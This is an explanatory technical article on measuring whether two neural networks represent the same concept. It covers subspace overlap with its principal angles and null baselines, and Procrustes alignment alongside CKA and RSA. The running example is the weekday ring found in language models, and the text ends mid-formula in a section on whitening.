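# Comparing neural representations of the same concept: subspace overlap and Procrustes alignment

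## What is compared when two networks represent the same concept?

A neural network turns every input into long lists of numbers, and researchers who want to know how it handles a concept (a day of the week, a language, the truth of a claim) look for the concept in those numbers. They can also compare the numbers from two networks, or two parts of one network, that both handle the concept. Subspace overlap measures how much the two representations lie along the same directions. Procrustes alignment rotates one representation to bring it as close as possible to the other, then tests whether they have the same internal shape. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of networks.

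### Activations, layers and tokens

Most of the research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and the network looks up a starting vector for each token. The vectors then go through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, each layer applies a linear projection to the current vector, computes something from the result, and adds its output back to the vector. The vector at any depth, called the residual stream, is therefore the starting vector plus the sum of everything the earlier layers have added. It contains a few hundred numbers in small models and can contain tens of thousands in large ones.

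An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer and one position for a given input. For the sentence "On Monday, she missed her train," the activation at the token "Monday" after layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, is a list of 4,096 numbers. The same word in another sentence gives a somewhat different list, because layers move information between positions.

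To compare two representations, researchers feed the same inputs to both networks and stack the activations into two matrices. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, uses N for the number of rows, one per input, and D for the number of columns, one per coordinate. Row 5 of each matrix comes from the same input. The columns need not correspond across the two matrices, which may not even have the same number of them.

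The days of the week make a good running example. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) put each of the seven days into 20 sentence templates and averaged the activations for each day. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives seven points, which form a 7 × 4,096 matrix with one row per day. The same procedure on the older GPT-2 XL gives a 7 × 1,600 matrix.

### Centring

Before comparing matrices, analysts usually centre each one by subtracting its column means from every row, which moves the mean of the points to the origin. Suppose the points are evenly spaced around a ring of radius 1, whose centre is 10 units from the origin in a direction perpendicular to the ring's plane. Two points on opposite sides of the ring then have a cosine of 0.98 (1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles). After centring, their cosine is −1. Centring removes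 the effect of the ring's position, which almost entirely determined the first cosine, so the second reflects how the points are arranged.

Activations also need to be centred before fitting a rotation, because a rotation turns points about the origin and cannot shift them all by a constant offset. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore subtracts each language's mean before fitting a rotation from a model's activations for one language to its activations for English.

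Subtracting one mean per matrix is sometimes not enough. Gupta and colleagues also collected weekday names from web text, where the preceding words vary freely. The activations for a single day had a scatter of 0.65 ring radii, compared with a spacing of 0.90 between neighbouring days. They then took each excerpt, swapped in the other six days, and subtracted the mean of the seven variants. The scatter fell to 0.23, which shows that most of it came from context shifting the activations for all seven days in the same way.

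However, centring removes whatever all seven days share, including anything that marks them as weekdays, because it subtracts their mean. A comparison of centred weekday matrices therefore covers only the differences between days.

### A direction, a subspace and a shape

The simplest description of a concept is a single direction. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) treat a concept as anything one can vary in isolation, and look for its direction in the differences between the vectors of words that differ only in that respect. If gender has a direction, the step from "king" to "queen" should be parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". Park and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that these directions are connected to linear probing, which reads a concept off a weighted sum of the coordinates, and to steering,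 which adds a vector to the activations to change the output.

One direction is enough for a concept with two values, but it works poorly for the seven days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days arranged in calendar order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. If the days are evenly spaced and the circle is projected onto a line through Monday and the circle's center, Tuesday lands on the same point as Sunday, Wednesday on Saturday, and Thursday on Friday. The direction "Monday minus the average day" is real, but it gives only four positions for seven days.

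The second description is the concept subspace, the low-dimensional space that several directions span. The centred points for the seven days of the week sum to zero, so they span at most six dimensions, and their circle occupies only two. Engels and colleagues tested whether models rely on this plane by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answers 31 of the 49 possible questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answers 29. The researchers moved the activation at the day token to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day, so little else at that position seems to matter for the sum.

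A plane can also separate one concept from another. When Gupta and colleagues varied the hour in "It was {time} on {day}", 99.8% of the variation between hours fell outside the weekday plane.

But the plane doesn't specify how the points are arranged within it. If Tuesday and Friday swap places on the circle, the seven points still span the same plane. The third description, shape, includes this arrangement. The shape of a set of points is what remains when position, overall size, rotation and reflection are ignored. For seven points, it is given by the 21 distances between them, up to a common scale. On a perfectly regular ring, neighbouring days would be 51.4° apart. Gupta and colleagues measured gaps from 44.3° to 59.8°, so the real ring is slightly uneven, and that unevenness is part of its shape.

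Shape here refers only to the seven points and the 21 distances between them, which are the same whether the model represents time continuously or as seven discrete states. Engels and colleagues took the small shifts produced by phrases like "very early on Monday" as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts, but found that "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size, and that steering up to halfway towards a neighbouring day moved the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Their results fit seven discrete states better than a continuous ring, though they acknowledge that their sensitivity measurements depend partly on there being seven discrete weekday tokens.

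### Why coordinates do not carry over between models

All activations at one layer of one model share the same coordinates. The same weights multiply coordinate 17 of "Monday" and coordinate 17 of "Tuesday", so it makes sense to compute the cosine between the two vectors or to compare the weekday plane with another concept's plane. Comparisons across layers need more care. Engels and colleagues fitted a plane at layer 8 of Mistral 7B that had practically no effect when they used it to intervene at layer 6, although a plane they had found at layer 8 by a different method still worked at layer 6.

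Between separately trained models the shared coordinates are gone, and a short piece of algebra, which *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, shows why. Write one block of a transformer as F(x) = W σ(R x), where R is the matrix that reads from the residual stream, σ is the nonlinear step in the middle and W is the matrix that writes back. Let Q be any rotation or reflection, so that QᵀQ is the identity. Now change three things:

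- replace every activation x with Qx
- replace R with RQᵀ
- replace W with QW

The new block computes QW σ(RQᵀQx) = QW σ(Rx) = QF(x), which is the old output, rotated. Adding it to the stream gives Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x)), so the next block receives its old input, rotated, and the same substitution works there. The normalisation step between blocks divides a vector by its length, which rotation doesn't change, so the normalised vector is also the old one, rotated. If the last matrix undoes the rotation, the model's output is unchanged. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models at low numerical precision, depends on being able to rotate the stream without changing the output.

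If we copy a model and rotate the copy's internal representations at random, the two models still behave identically on every input. The cosine between their "Monday" directions, however, could be anything from −1 to 1, and with 4,096 coordinates it will nearly always be within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine near zero therefore doesn't show that two models represent Monday in unrelated ways. Ordinary training doesn't favor one rotation over another (with one qualification, below), so there is no reason to expect two models that start from different random weights to end up with the same one.

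Park and colleagues looked only at the last step, where the model turns vectors into word probabilities, and concluded that training fixes the representation of words at best up to an invertible affine map, which may stretch and shear as well as rotate. On that basis alone, even the angles inside a single model would be arbitrary. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) argues that the normalisation steps remove this freedom. They depend on a vector's length, which stretching would change, so the model's function does determine its internal angles. Rotation is therefore the natural difference to disregard. This does not show that two independently trained models differ *only* by a rotation, which is a much stronger claim and has to be tested empirically.

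*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) took language models trained separately on single languages and measured how often the nearest activation in the second model was the correct match for an activation in the first. It was correct 0.2% of the time with raw coordinates and 88.7% of the time after a single fitted rotation.

Those models differ in both language and random starting point. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) removed the language difference by comparing nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a small model, with different random seeds. He trained a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rebuilds activations out of learned features) on one run and applied it to the others. From the middle layers onward, it did worse than guessing the average activation, but applying one rotation per pair of runs largely corrected this. The paper is weaker support than the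 retrieval result because it is a single-author preprint on very small models and has a puzzling result. Features learned separately in two runs matched at cosines above 0.9 before any rotation, which should not happen if the runs differ by a random rotation.

*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) compared the languages inside one multilingual model directly, but had to apply a fitted rotation to the separate English, Chinese and French versions of the language model BERT before comparing them.

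However, individual coordinates are less arbitrary than the algebra implies. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that some coordinates of trained models behave unusually, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that normalisation layers with a separate gain for each coordinate also distinguish the coordinate axes from other directions. Neither effect is a reason to expect coordinate 17 of one model to correspond to coordinate 17 of another.

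Two networks' representations often can't be compared coordinate by coordinate. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, imagines two image classifiers of similar accuracy, one of which encodes a Persian cat in 512 numbers and the other in 2,048. The cosine between those two vectors is undefined. Even when two separately trained models use the same number of dimensions, a cosine or subspace overlap between them is not meaningful until a map connects their coordinates.

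### Why the rows must match

Such a map, called an alignment map, has to be fitted to matched pairs of activations, one from each model, for the same word, sentence or concept. Suppose both models represent the weekdays as seven evenly spaced points on a circle. The circle looks the same after one seventh of a turn, so without labels, a fit that sends Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and so on is as good as the correct one. Counting reflections, there are 14 equally good fits, and labels are needed to identify the correct one. Weekday names are easy to match because each is a single token in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL, but different models split many other words into different tokens, which makes it less clear which activations to pair.

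Matched rows do not help if the map is too flexible. Klabunde and colleagues report the objection that a measure invariant to all invertible linear maps treats all full-rank representations as equivalent when there are more coordinates than inputs. With seven days and 4,096 coordinates, an unrestricted linear map could carry the weekday ring exactly onto seven random points, but a rotation could not, because it preserves every distance and angle.

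Once the matrices are centred and their rows matched, we can separately test whether two representations use the same directions and whether they have the same shape. The angles between the two concept subspaces show whether the directions match, provided the representations share a coordinate system. To compare shapes, we find the rotation that best fits one set of points to the other and measure the remaining difference. This works for any two models, whatever their axes.

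## How does subspace overlap test for shared directions?

Suppose a multilingual model arranges the weekdays in one plane when it reads English and in another when it reads French. Both planes lie in the same coordinate system, so we can measure the angles between them. We first estimate a subspace for each condition, then give each subspace a basis of perpendicular unit vectors, and finally take the singular values of the product of the two bases.

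### Estimating the subspaces

There are three common ways to estimate a concept subspace:

- **Principal components** are the directions along which the centred activations vary most. They describe the concept only if the inputs hold everything else fairly constant.
- **Class means** are the average activations for each value of the concept, such as each weekday. After centring, they span the subspace.
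- **Probe weights** are the weight vectors of a linear classifier trained to predict the value from the activation.

Taking the difference between class means and training a linear classifier can give different directions for the same concept, even on the same data. Suppose the means of two classes differ only in coordinate 1, and within each class coordinates 1 and 2 both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The difference between the means points along (1, 0). The best linear classifier points along (1, −0.9), because subtracting coordinate 2 cancels much of the noise in coordinate 1. The two directions are 42° apart.

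Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, found a similar disagreement in BERT, using short biographies labelled by gender and profession. They compared the subspace spanned by a logistic regression probe's weights with that of LEACE, a concept-erasure method whose subspace is the span of the differences between class means. The two subspaces differed, but a classifier could predict gender from either one as accurately as from the whole activation. A low overlap between two conditions may therefore mean only that the estimator found different parts of a redundant representation. Using the same estimator for both conditions helps, but a probe's direction still depends on the noise in each condition.

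The estimated vectors usually have different lengths and are not perpendicular. To get an orthonormal basis for their span, we stack them as the columns of a matrix Y, compute the singular value decomposition Y = UΣVᵀ, and keep the columns of U with nonzero singular values. Principal components are already orthonormal, so they don't need this step.

### From two bases to a set of angles

The subspaces A and B have dimensions m and n and basis matrices Q_A and Q_B. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any unit vector in A and any in B. The second is the smallest angle between unit vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on until the smaller subspace has no directions left.

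Every unit vector in A has the form Q_A g, where g is a unit vector of m numbers, and every unit vector in B has the form Q_B h. The cosine between them is gᵀ(Q_AᵀQ_B)h, and its maximum is the largest singular value of Q_AᵀQ_B. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) prove in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* that requiring later pairs to be perpendicular to earlier ones gives the remaining singular values in order. The singular values are therefore the cosines of the principal angles.

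For example, let A be the plane of the x and y axes, and let B contain the x axis and a vector tilted 60° from the y axis towards the z axis. With these bases, Q_AᵀQ_B is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.5, so the angles are 0° and 60°. Rotating B's basis by 45° within its plane changes the entries to 0.71, −0.71, 0.35 and 0.35. None of these entries alone shows that the planes share a direction, but the singular values are still 1 and 0.5. Comparing the first principal components of the two conditions can miss a shared direction in the same way.

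When both subspaces are one-dimensional, Q_AᵀQ_B is the cosine between two unit vectors. Its singular value is the absolute value of that cosine, so an overlap score loses the sign and treats a reversed axis as a perfect match. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded from 726 neurons while people chased moving prey on a screen. They trained a classifier to tell left from right using activity related to the player's own position, then applied it to activity related to the prey the player was not chasing. Its accuracy was 0.32, reliably below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which indicates that the left–right axis was reversed.

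Canonical correlation analysis also uses principal angles. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that canonical correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the *column* spaces of two data matrices. Those spaces describe patterns across inputs, so comparing them doesn't require the shared coordinates that subspace overlap needs to compare directions in activation space.

### Reducing the angles to one score

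Different pairs of planes can have the same score on one summary and different scores on another:

| Principal angles | Mean angle | Mean cosine | Mean squared cosine | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° and 60° | 30° | 0.75 | 0.625 | 60° |
| 0° and 90° | 45° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 90° |
| 45° and 45° | 45° | 0.71 | 0.50 | 45° |

The last two rows have the same mean squared cosine, but one pair of planes shares a direction exactly and the other shares none. The full list of angles shows the difference. The largest angle is useful for checking that *every* direction matches, but one badly estimated direction can push it close to 90°.

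Subspace overlap, as used here, is the mean squared cosine:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + …) / min(m, n) = ‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖² / min(m, n)

Here ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix, so we can compute the score without finding the individual angles. The sum before division is called the projection kernel. If both subspaces are built from the same set of perpendicular axes, it equals the number of axes they share. Overlap is also the expected squared length of a random unit vector from the smaller subspace after we project it onto the larger one.

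### Weighting directions by variance

The mean squared cosine gives every direction in a subspace the same weight, even if the activations barely vary along some of them. The alignment index weights directions by variance instead. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) used it in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* to compare neural activity in monkeys before and during a reach.

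They found the top ten principal components for each period. They then measured how much of the preparatory variance the ten movement components captured, and divided it by the amount the ten preparatory components captured, which is the most that any ten-dimensional subspace can. If C is the covariance of preparatory activity, D holds the ten movement components and λ₁ to λ₁₀ are the largest eigenvalues of C, the index is

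tr(DᵀCD) / (λ₁ + … + λ₁₀)

The index runs from 0 to 1. It would equal the mean squared cosine if the preparatory activity varied equally in ten directions and not at all in any others.

The index is asymmetric because only one condition supplies the variance. Suppose condition A has variance 9 along x and 1 along y, while condition B has variance 1 along x and 9 along z. Their planes share only the x axis, so their overlap is 0.5. The index is 0.9 when A supplies the variance, because B's plane captures 90% of it, and 0.1 when B does, because A's plane captures only 10%. A study that reports the index should therefore say which condition supplied the variance.

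The denominator also affects the result. Chericoni and colleagues found that the top ten components for the player's own position captured 70.7% of the variance in the neurons' maps of that position and 12.4% of the variance in their maps of the chased prey. Dividing that 12.4% by the share of variance that the prey maps' own top ten components captured gave an alignment index of 0.15.

### Subspaces of different sizes

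If a two-dimensional subspace lies entirely inside an eight-dimensional one, both principal angles are 0° and the overlap is 1, even though the larger subspace has six more dimensions. Dividing the projection kernel, which is 2 here, by each subspace's dimension gives two containment scores. The score is 2/2 = 1 for the smaller subspace, because all of it lies in the larger one, and 2/8 = 0.25 for the larger subspace, because only a quarter of its dimensions are shared.

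*Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (Fang, Tzou and colleagues, 2026) divides by √(mn) instead, which gives the geometric mean of the two scores, 0.5 in this example. This score penalises a difference in size but doesn't show which subspace contains the other.

Containment mattered in the motor cortex study because several earlier models placed preparatory activity in a subset of the movement dimensions. Elsayed and colleagues simulated four models, including some of this kind, and all four had a substantially higher alignment index than the recordings, which were close to zero.

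Naowarat and colleagues use "containment" differently, to mean that a subspace holds all the information about a concept. They train one classifier on the activations projected into the subspace and another on what remains outside it. In BERT, the first classifier did well with the logistic regression subspace for gender, but much of the gender information remained outside that subspace. Two such subspaces could overlap completely while the information outside them differed, and principal angles would not detect the difference.

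### What unrelated subspaces score

Overlap between unrelated subspaces is rarely exactly zero. To find the expected value, fix A and choose B at random, with every orientation equally likely. Take d perpendicular unit vectors that span the whole space and project each onto B. The squared lengths of the projections always sum to n, the dimension of B. No vector is favoured, so each has an expected squared length of n/d. The m basis vectors of A therefore contribute mn/d to the projection kernel on average, and dividing by the smaller dimension gives

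expected overlap = max(m, n) / d

For two random 16-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, the expected mean squared cosine is 16/4,096, or about 0.004, so the root mean square cosine is about 0.06. The largest cosine is higher because it comes from the best-matching pair of directions. It equals the largest singular value of Q_AᵀQ_B, whose entries behave roughly like independent random numbers with standard deviation 1/√d. For a large m × n matrix of this kind, the largest singular value is close to (√m + √n)/√d, which is 0.125 here. For a matrix as small as 16 × 16, it is slightly lower, about 0.12.

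A cosine of 0.12 for the best match between two 16-dimensional subspaces is what we would expect by chance, even though it is nearly eight times the typical chance value of 1/64 for two directions chosen in advance. The largest cosine between two subspaces therefore needs to be compared with the largest cosines expected by chance for subspaces of the same dimensions.

The mean squared cosine varies very little by chance. The variance formula that Yamagiwa and colleagues derive for subspaces of equal size gives a standard deviation of about 0.0003 in the 16-dimensional case. An overlap of 0.006 would therefore be tiny even though it is six standard deviations above chance.

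An overlap can be far above the random average and still be small, as Yamagiwa and colleagues' measurements on GPT-2 small show. They compared the 64-dimensional subspaces that attention heads, the components that move information between positions, read from or write to in a 768-dimensional space. These subspaces come from the model's weights rather than its activations, but the geometry is the same. Random subspaces would have an average projection kernel of 5.33, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Across 41,184 comparisons between weights of the same type, the average was 7.65, more than 20 standard deviations higher. As overlaps, however, these averages are only 0.083 and 0.120. They also warn against using the random distribution for significance tests, because even the type of comparison closest to it had a noticeably different spread.

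### A null that matches the data

The formula max(m, n)/d assumes that a subspace could point anywhere, but activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Fang and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model, while it solved mathematics problems. The variance along successive principal directions fell by several orders of magnitude within the first few hundred. (They used uncentred activations, so the first directions also include the mean.)

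When a model's activations vary mostly along a few directions, the subspaces for two unrelated concepts will both tend to lie along those directions, which raises their overlap. If activations filled only 100 of 4,096 dimensions evenly, two random 16-dimensional subspaces within those 100 would have an expected overlap of 0.16, about forty times the expected overlap in the full space.

When the variance is uneven, the participation ratio gives an effective number of dimensions. It is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the principal directions. The expected squared cosine between two random vectors drawn with that covariance is roughly one over the participation ratio. If the ratio is 20, the root mean square cosine is about 0.22, compared with 0.016 for random vectors with equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions.

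We can build a better null by sampling vectors from a Gaussian distribution with the data's own covariance, orthonormalising them, computing the score, and repeating. Elsayed and colleagues sampled 10,000 random subspaces according to the covariance of their recordings across the whole task. The real alignment index between the preparatory and movement subspaces was lower than this null predicted, so they concluded that the two subspaces were closer to orthogonal than random subspaces drawn from the same activity would be.

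The uniform formula would have made that hard to see. It predicts an overlap of only 0.08 for ten-dimensional subspaces among one monkey's 127 neurons, so an index close to zero would look unremarkable. Chericoni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their alignment indices of 0.12 to 0.17, which were above zero but significantly below their random control.

A covariance-matched null may make a genuine match look like chance if the concept accounts for most of the variance in the data, because the random subspaces will then also point along the concept's directions. Estimating the covariance from a broader set of inputs reduces this problem.

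Sampling error lowers overlap scores, because two estimates of the *same* subspace from limited data won't match perfectly. Fang and colleagues used different numbers of examples to estimate the subspace in which Qwen's activations had almost no variance. As the number of examples grew, the estimate's similarity to one from 4,096 examples rose quickly and, for most layers, largely levelled off beyond 512. For a concept subspace, splitting each condition's data in half and comparing the estimates from the two halves gives the highest score to expect given sampling error.

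### Choosing the number of dimensions

The number of dimensions, k, can change the result completely. Suppose two conditions vary in the same plane, but the first varies most along x and the second most along y. Their overlap is 0 at k = 1 and 1 at k = 2. If the conditions instead share only their strongest direction and their other directions are orthogonal, overlap falls from 1 at k = 1 to 0.5 at k = 2 and 0.25 at k = 4.

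The overlap expected by chance also rises with k. Fang and colleagues kept enough directions to account for 99% of the total squared size of the activations. At the input to the attention step in layer 30 of Qwen2.5-3B, that took 1,655 of 2,048 directions. Two random subspaces of that size would have an overlap of 0.81 and share at least 1,262 dimensions, because the full space is too small for them to be separate. A 99% threshold suits their purpose of finding directions that reasoning barely uses, but it would be a poor choice for testing whether two concepts share directions.

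Elsayed and colleagues fixed k at ten for the alignment index. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* also compares preparation and movement, but estimates dimension with the participation ratio, which gives 5 and 7 for one monkey and 8 and 7 for another. Again, the components from one period captured little of the variance in the other. When a concept's dimension is uncertain, plotting overlap against k, with the null recomputed at each value, shows whether a result depends on the choice of k.

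### What overlap ignores

Subspace overlap doesn't depend on where the points lie within each subspace, so swapping Tuesday and Friday on the weekday circle leaves the overlap at 1. Elsayed and colleagues illustrate this with six hypothetical conditions whose points lie along a line in neural space during one computation and along the same line, in a different order, during a second.

Conversely, two sets of points can lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces but have closely related arrangements. Chericoni and colleagues found an alignment index of only 0.13 between the maps for the chased prey and the other prey. They then isolated an orthogonal four-dimensional subspace for each and fitted a linear transformation from one to the other, which explained 85% of the variance for locations left out of the fit. The transformation was not restricted to a rotation, so this result shows that the two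 arrangements are related, but not that they have the same shape.

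## How does Procrustes alignment test for shared shape?

Procrustes alignment allows only rotations and reflections, unlike the linear map that Chericoni and colleagues fitted. Any mismatch that remains after the best alignment is therefore a difference in shape.

### Finding the best rotation

Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two models for the same N inputs. We centre both and divide each by its overall size ‖X‖ or ‖Y‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that both have size 1. For now, both have D columns. The task is to find the D × D matrix W that minimises

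‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I

The constraint makes W a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Expanding the square gives

‖XW − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(WᵀXᵀY)

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term contains no W because a rotation preserves lengths, so ‖XW‖ = ‖X‖. Minimising the distance therefore means maximising tr(WᵀXᵀY).

Take the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Moving the last matrix in a product to the front doesn't change the trace, so

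tr(WᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(ZΣ) = Z₁₁σ₁ + Z₂₂σ₂ + …, where Z = VᵀWᵀU

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is also orthogonal, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The trace is therefore at most σ₁ + σ₂ + …, and it reaches that maximum when Z is the identity, which happens when W = UVᵀ.

Since both matrices have size 1, the smallest squared distance is 2 − 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …). The sum of the singular values is the Procrustes similarity, s. It is 1 when some rotation or reflection maps X exactly onto Y, and 0 when every column of X is uncorrelated with every column of Y.

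Swapping Tuesday and Friday on the weekday ring left the subspace overlap at 1, but it lowers the Procrustes similarity s to 0.543 if the ring is perfectly regular. To calculate this, we can draw the first axis through Sunday and the second parallel to the line from Tuesday to Friday. Tuesday and Friday then have the same first coordinate, so the swap changes only their second coordinates. For the original ring X and the swapped ring Y, XᵀY is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.500 and −0.043. Its singular values are 0.500 and 0.043, which sum to 0.543.

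The best W keeps the first axis and reverses the second. This flips the original ring so that Tuesday, Friday and Sunday land exactly on their counterparts, but Wednesday and Thursday land on each other's counterparts, as do Monday and Saturday. Tuesday and Friday, the two days that moved, therefore fit perfectly, while four days that didn't move fit poorly. Klabunde and colleagues describe a measure that takes the cosine between matching rows after alignment, which researchers have used to track how individual words change over time. Here it would give 1 for Tuesday and Friday but −0.22 for Monday and Saturday. A least-squares fit minimises the total error, so the rows with the largest errors aren't necessarily the ones that differ between the models.

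Several different numbers can describe the same fit. For the swapped ring, the similarity s is 0.54, the distance is 0.96, and the angle whose cosine is s is 57°. If the fit may also rescale X, the unexplained share of Y's variance is 1 − s², or 0.71.

Schönemann published the solution W = UVᵀ in *Psychometrika* in 1966. Researchers later used it to translate between languages by aligning their word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector. In 2013, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever used pairs of translated words to fit a linear map from one language's embeddings to another's. In 2015, Xing and colleagues restricted the map to rotations and reflections. Fitting this restricted map by least squares is the problem Schönemann solved, with the matched rows taken from a bilingual dictionary.

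### When a perfect rotation exists

The Gram matrix of X is XXᵀ, an N × N table whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the activations for inputs i and j. Some rotation or reflection maps X exactly onto Y if and only if their Gram matrices are equal.

One direction takes a single line. If Y = XW, then YYᵀ = XWWᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

Conversely, suppose XXᵀ = YYᵀ. The squared singular values of XᵀY are the eigenvalues of XᵀYYᵀX. Replacing YYᵀ with XXᵀ gives XᵀXXᵀX = (XᵀX)², so the singular values of XᵀY are the eigenvalues of XᵀX. Their sum is tr(XᵀX) = ‖X‖². X and Y also have the same norm, because ‖Y‖² = tr(YYᵀ) = tr(XXᵀ) = ‖X‖². The smallest squared distance is therefore ‖X‖² + ‖X‖² − 2‖X‖² = 0, and the best W maps X exactly onto Y.

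The Gram matrix G also determines every distance. The squared distance between points i and j is Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ. If the points are centred, the distances determine G too, so the weekdays' 21 distances contain the same information as their Gram matrix.

The link to Gram matrices also covers imperfect matches. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, prove that

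s = tr[(G_X^½ G_Y G_X^½)^½]

where G_X and G_Y are the Gram matrices of the centred, size-normalised data and the exponent ½ denotes a matrix square root. Quantum information theorists call this quantity the fidelity and use it to measure how hard two quantum states are to tell apart. The formula gives the Procrustes similarity without fitting a rotation. For the weekdays, it needs only 7 × 7 matrices, whereas W for Llama-3.1-8B would be 4,096 × 4,096.

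### CKA and representational similarity analysis

Two other popular methods also compare tables of pairwise relations, but they can rank the same models differently from Procrustes similarity.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is the cosine between two centred Gram matrices, treated as long lists of numbers:

CKA = tr(G_X G_Y) / (‖G_X‖ ‖G_Y‖)

This is the linear version of CKA, which uses ordinary inner products. Its numerator equals σ₁² + σ₂² + …, where the σs are again the singular values of XᵀY. Procrustes similarity adds up the singular values without squaring them, so CKA gives relatively more weight to the strongest shared patterns.

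Suppose model A has 60% of its variance along one direction and 10% along each of four others. Model B arranges the inputs in the same way as model A along the first direction but has no variance along the other four. Model C arranges the inputs in the same way as model A along all five directions, but has 20% of its variance along each.

| Compared with model A | Procrustes similarity | CKA |
|---|---|---|
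| Model B (first pattern only) | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Model C (all five, equally strong) | 0.91 | 0.71 |

CKA puts B much closer to A than C is, even though B has lost four of A's five patterns, while Procrustes similarity puts C closer. Both rankings are valid. CKA suits questions about the dominant pattern, and Procrustes similarity is better at detecting the loss of weaker ones.

Harvey and colleagues derived bounds on how far the two scores can diverge. If the Gram matrices have ranks r and r′, s² lies between CKA/√(rr′) and CKA times the smaller rank. For seven weekdays that span six dimensions in both models, a CKA of 0.5 implies only that s is at least 0.29. In their simulations with random matrices, the two scores could differ by a factor of two or three.

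Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in 2008. It has three steps:

1. For each network, make a table of the dissimilarity between every pair of inputs.
2. List the entries on one side of the table's diagonal (21 entries for the weekdays).
3. Correlate the two networks' lists, often with Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the entries.

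RSA with Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the distances, so it can miss large differences in shape. Three points on a line at positions 0, 1 and 3 have distances of 1, 2 and 3. A nearly equilateral triangle can have sides of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 in the same order. With Euclidean distances, RSA gives the line and the triangle a perfect score of 1, but their Procrustes similarity is only about 0.71. RSA can also give nearly identical shapes a low score. If a second triangle has sides of 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00, RSA gives the two triangles a score of −1, although their Procrustes similarity is above 0.99. The weekday ring is vulnerable to this second problem because a regular ring has only three different distances, each shared by seven pairs of days, so small amounts of noise can determine the order within each group.

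The results of RSA also depend on the dissimilarity measure. Klabunde and colleagues note that the original version correlates the activation vectors themselves, which involves subtracting the mean of each vector's coordinates. That mean changes when we rotate the coordinate system, so the original version can give different scores to two models that differ only by a rotation. Using Euclidean distances instead avoids this problem.

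### Choices that change the result

**Scale.** Dividing each matrix by its size removes overall differences in scale. Without this step, the method gives the size-and-shape distance. If Y is 2X, the similarity after normalisation is 1, but the size-and-shape distance is ‖X‖. The unnormalised version is useful only when the size of the activations means the same thing in both representations, as it might for two conditions at one layer.

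**Reflections.** Classical shape theory, which the statistician David Kendall developed from the 1970s, ignores rotations but counts mirror images as different. Researchers who compare networks usually allow reflections too, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary and swapping two neurons is a reflection. If the best W includes a reflection and we allow only rotations, we subtract the smallest singular value instead of adding it. For the swapped ring in two dimensions, this lowers the similarity from 0.543 to 0.457. In three or more dimensions, the restriction does not lower the similarity, because a rotation can turn the ring over. The restriction rarely matters for a few points in thousands of dimensions, but it can matter after reducing the data to two principal components.

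A stricter version allows W only to reorder neurons. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, extended it to networks of different widths by letting a neuron in one network match partially with several in the other. They found that the responses of individual neurons matched better than chance in deep layers of both artificial and biological networks, a similarity that rotation-invariant measures cannot detect.

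**Whitening.** Whitening rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, use an adjustable version that replaces the centred matrix X with

X(αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^−½)

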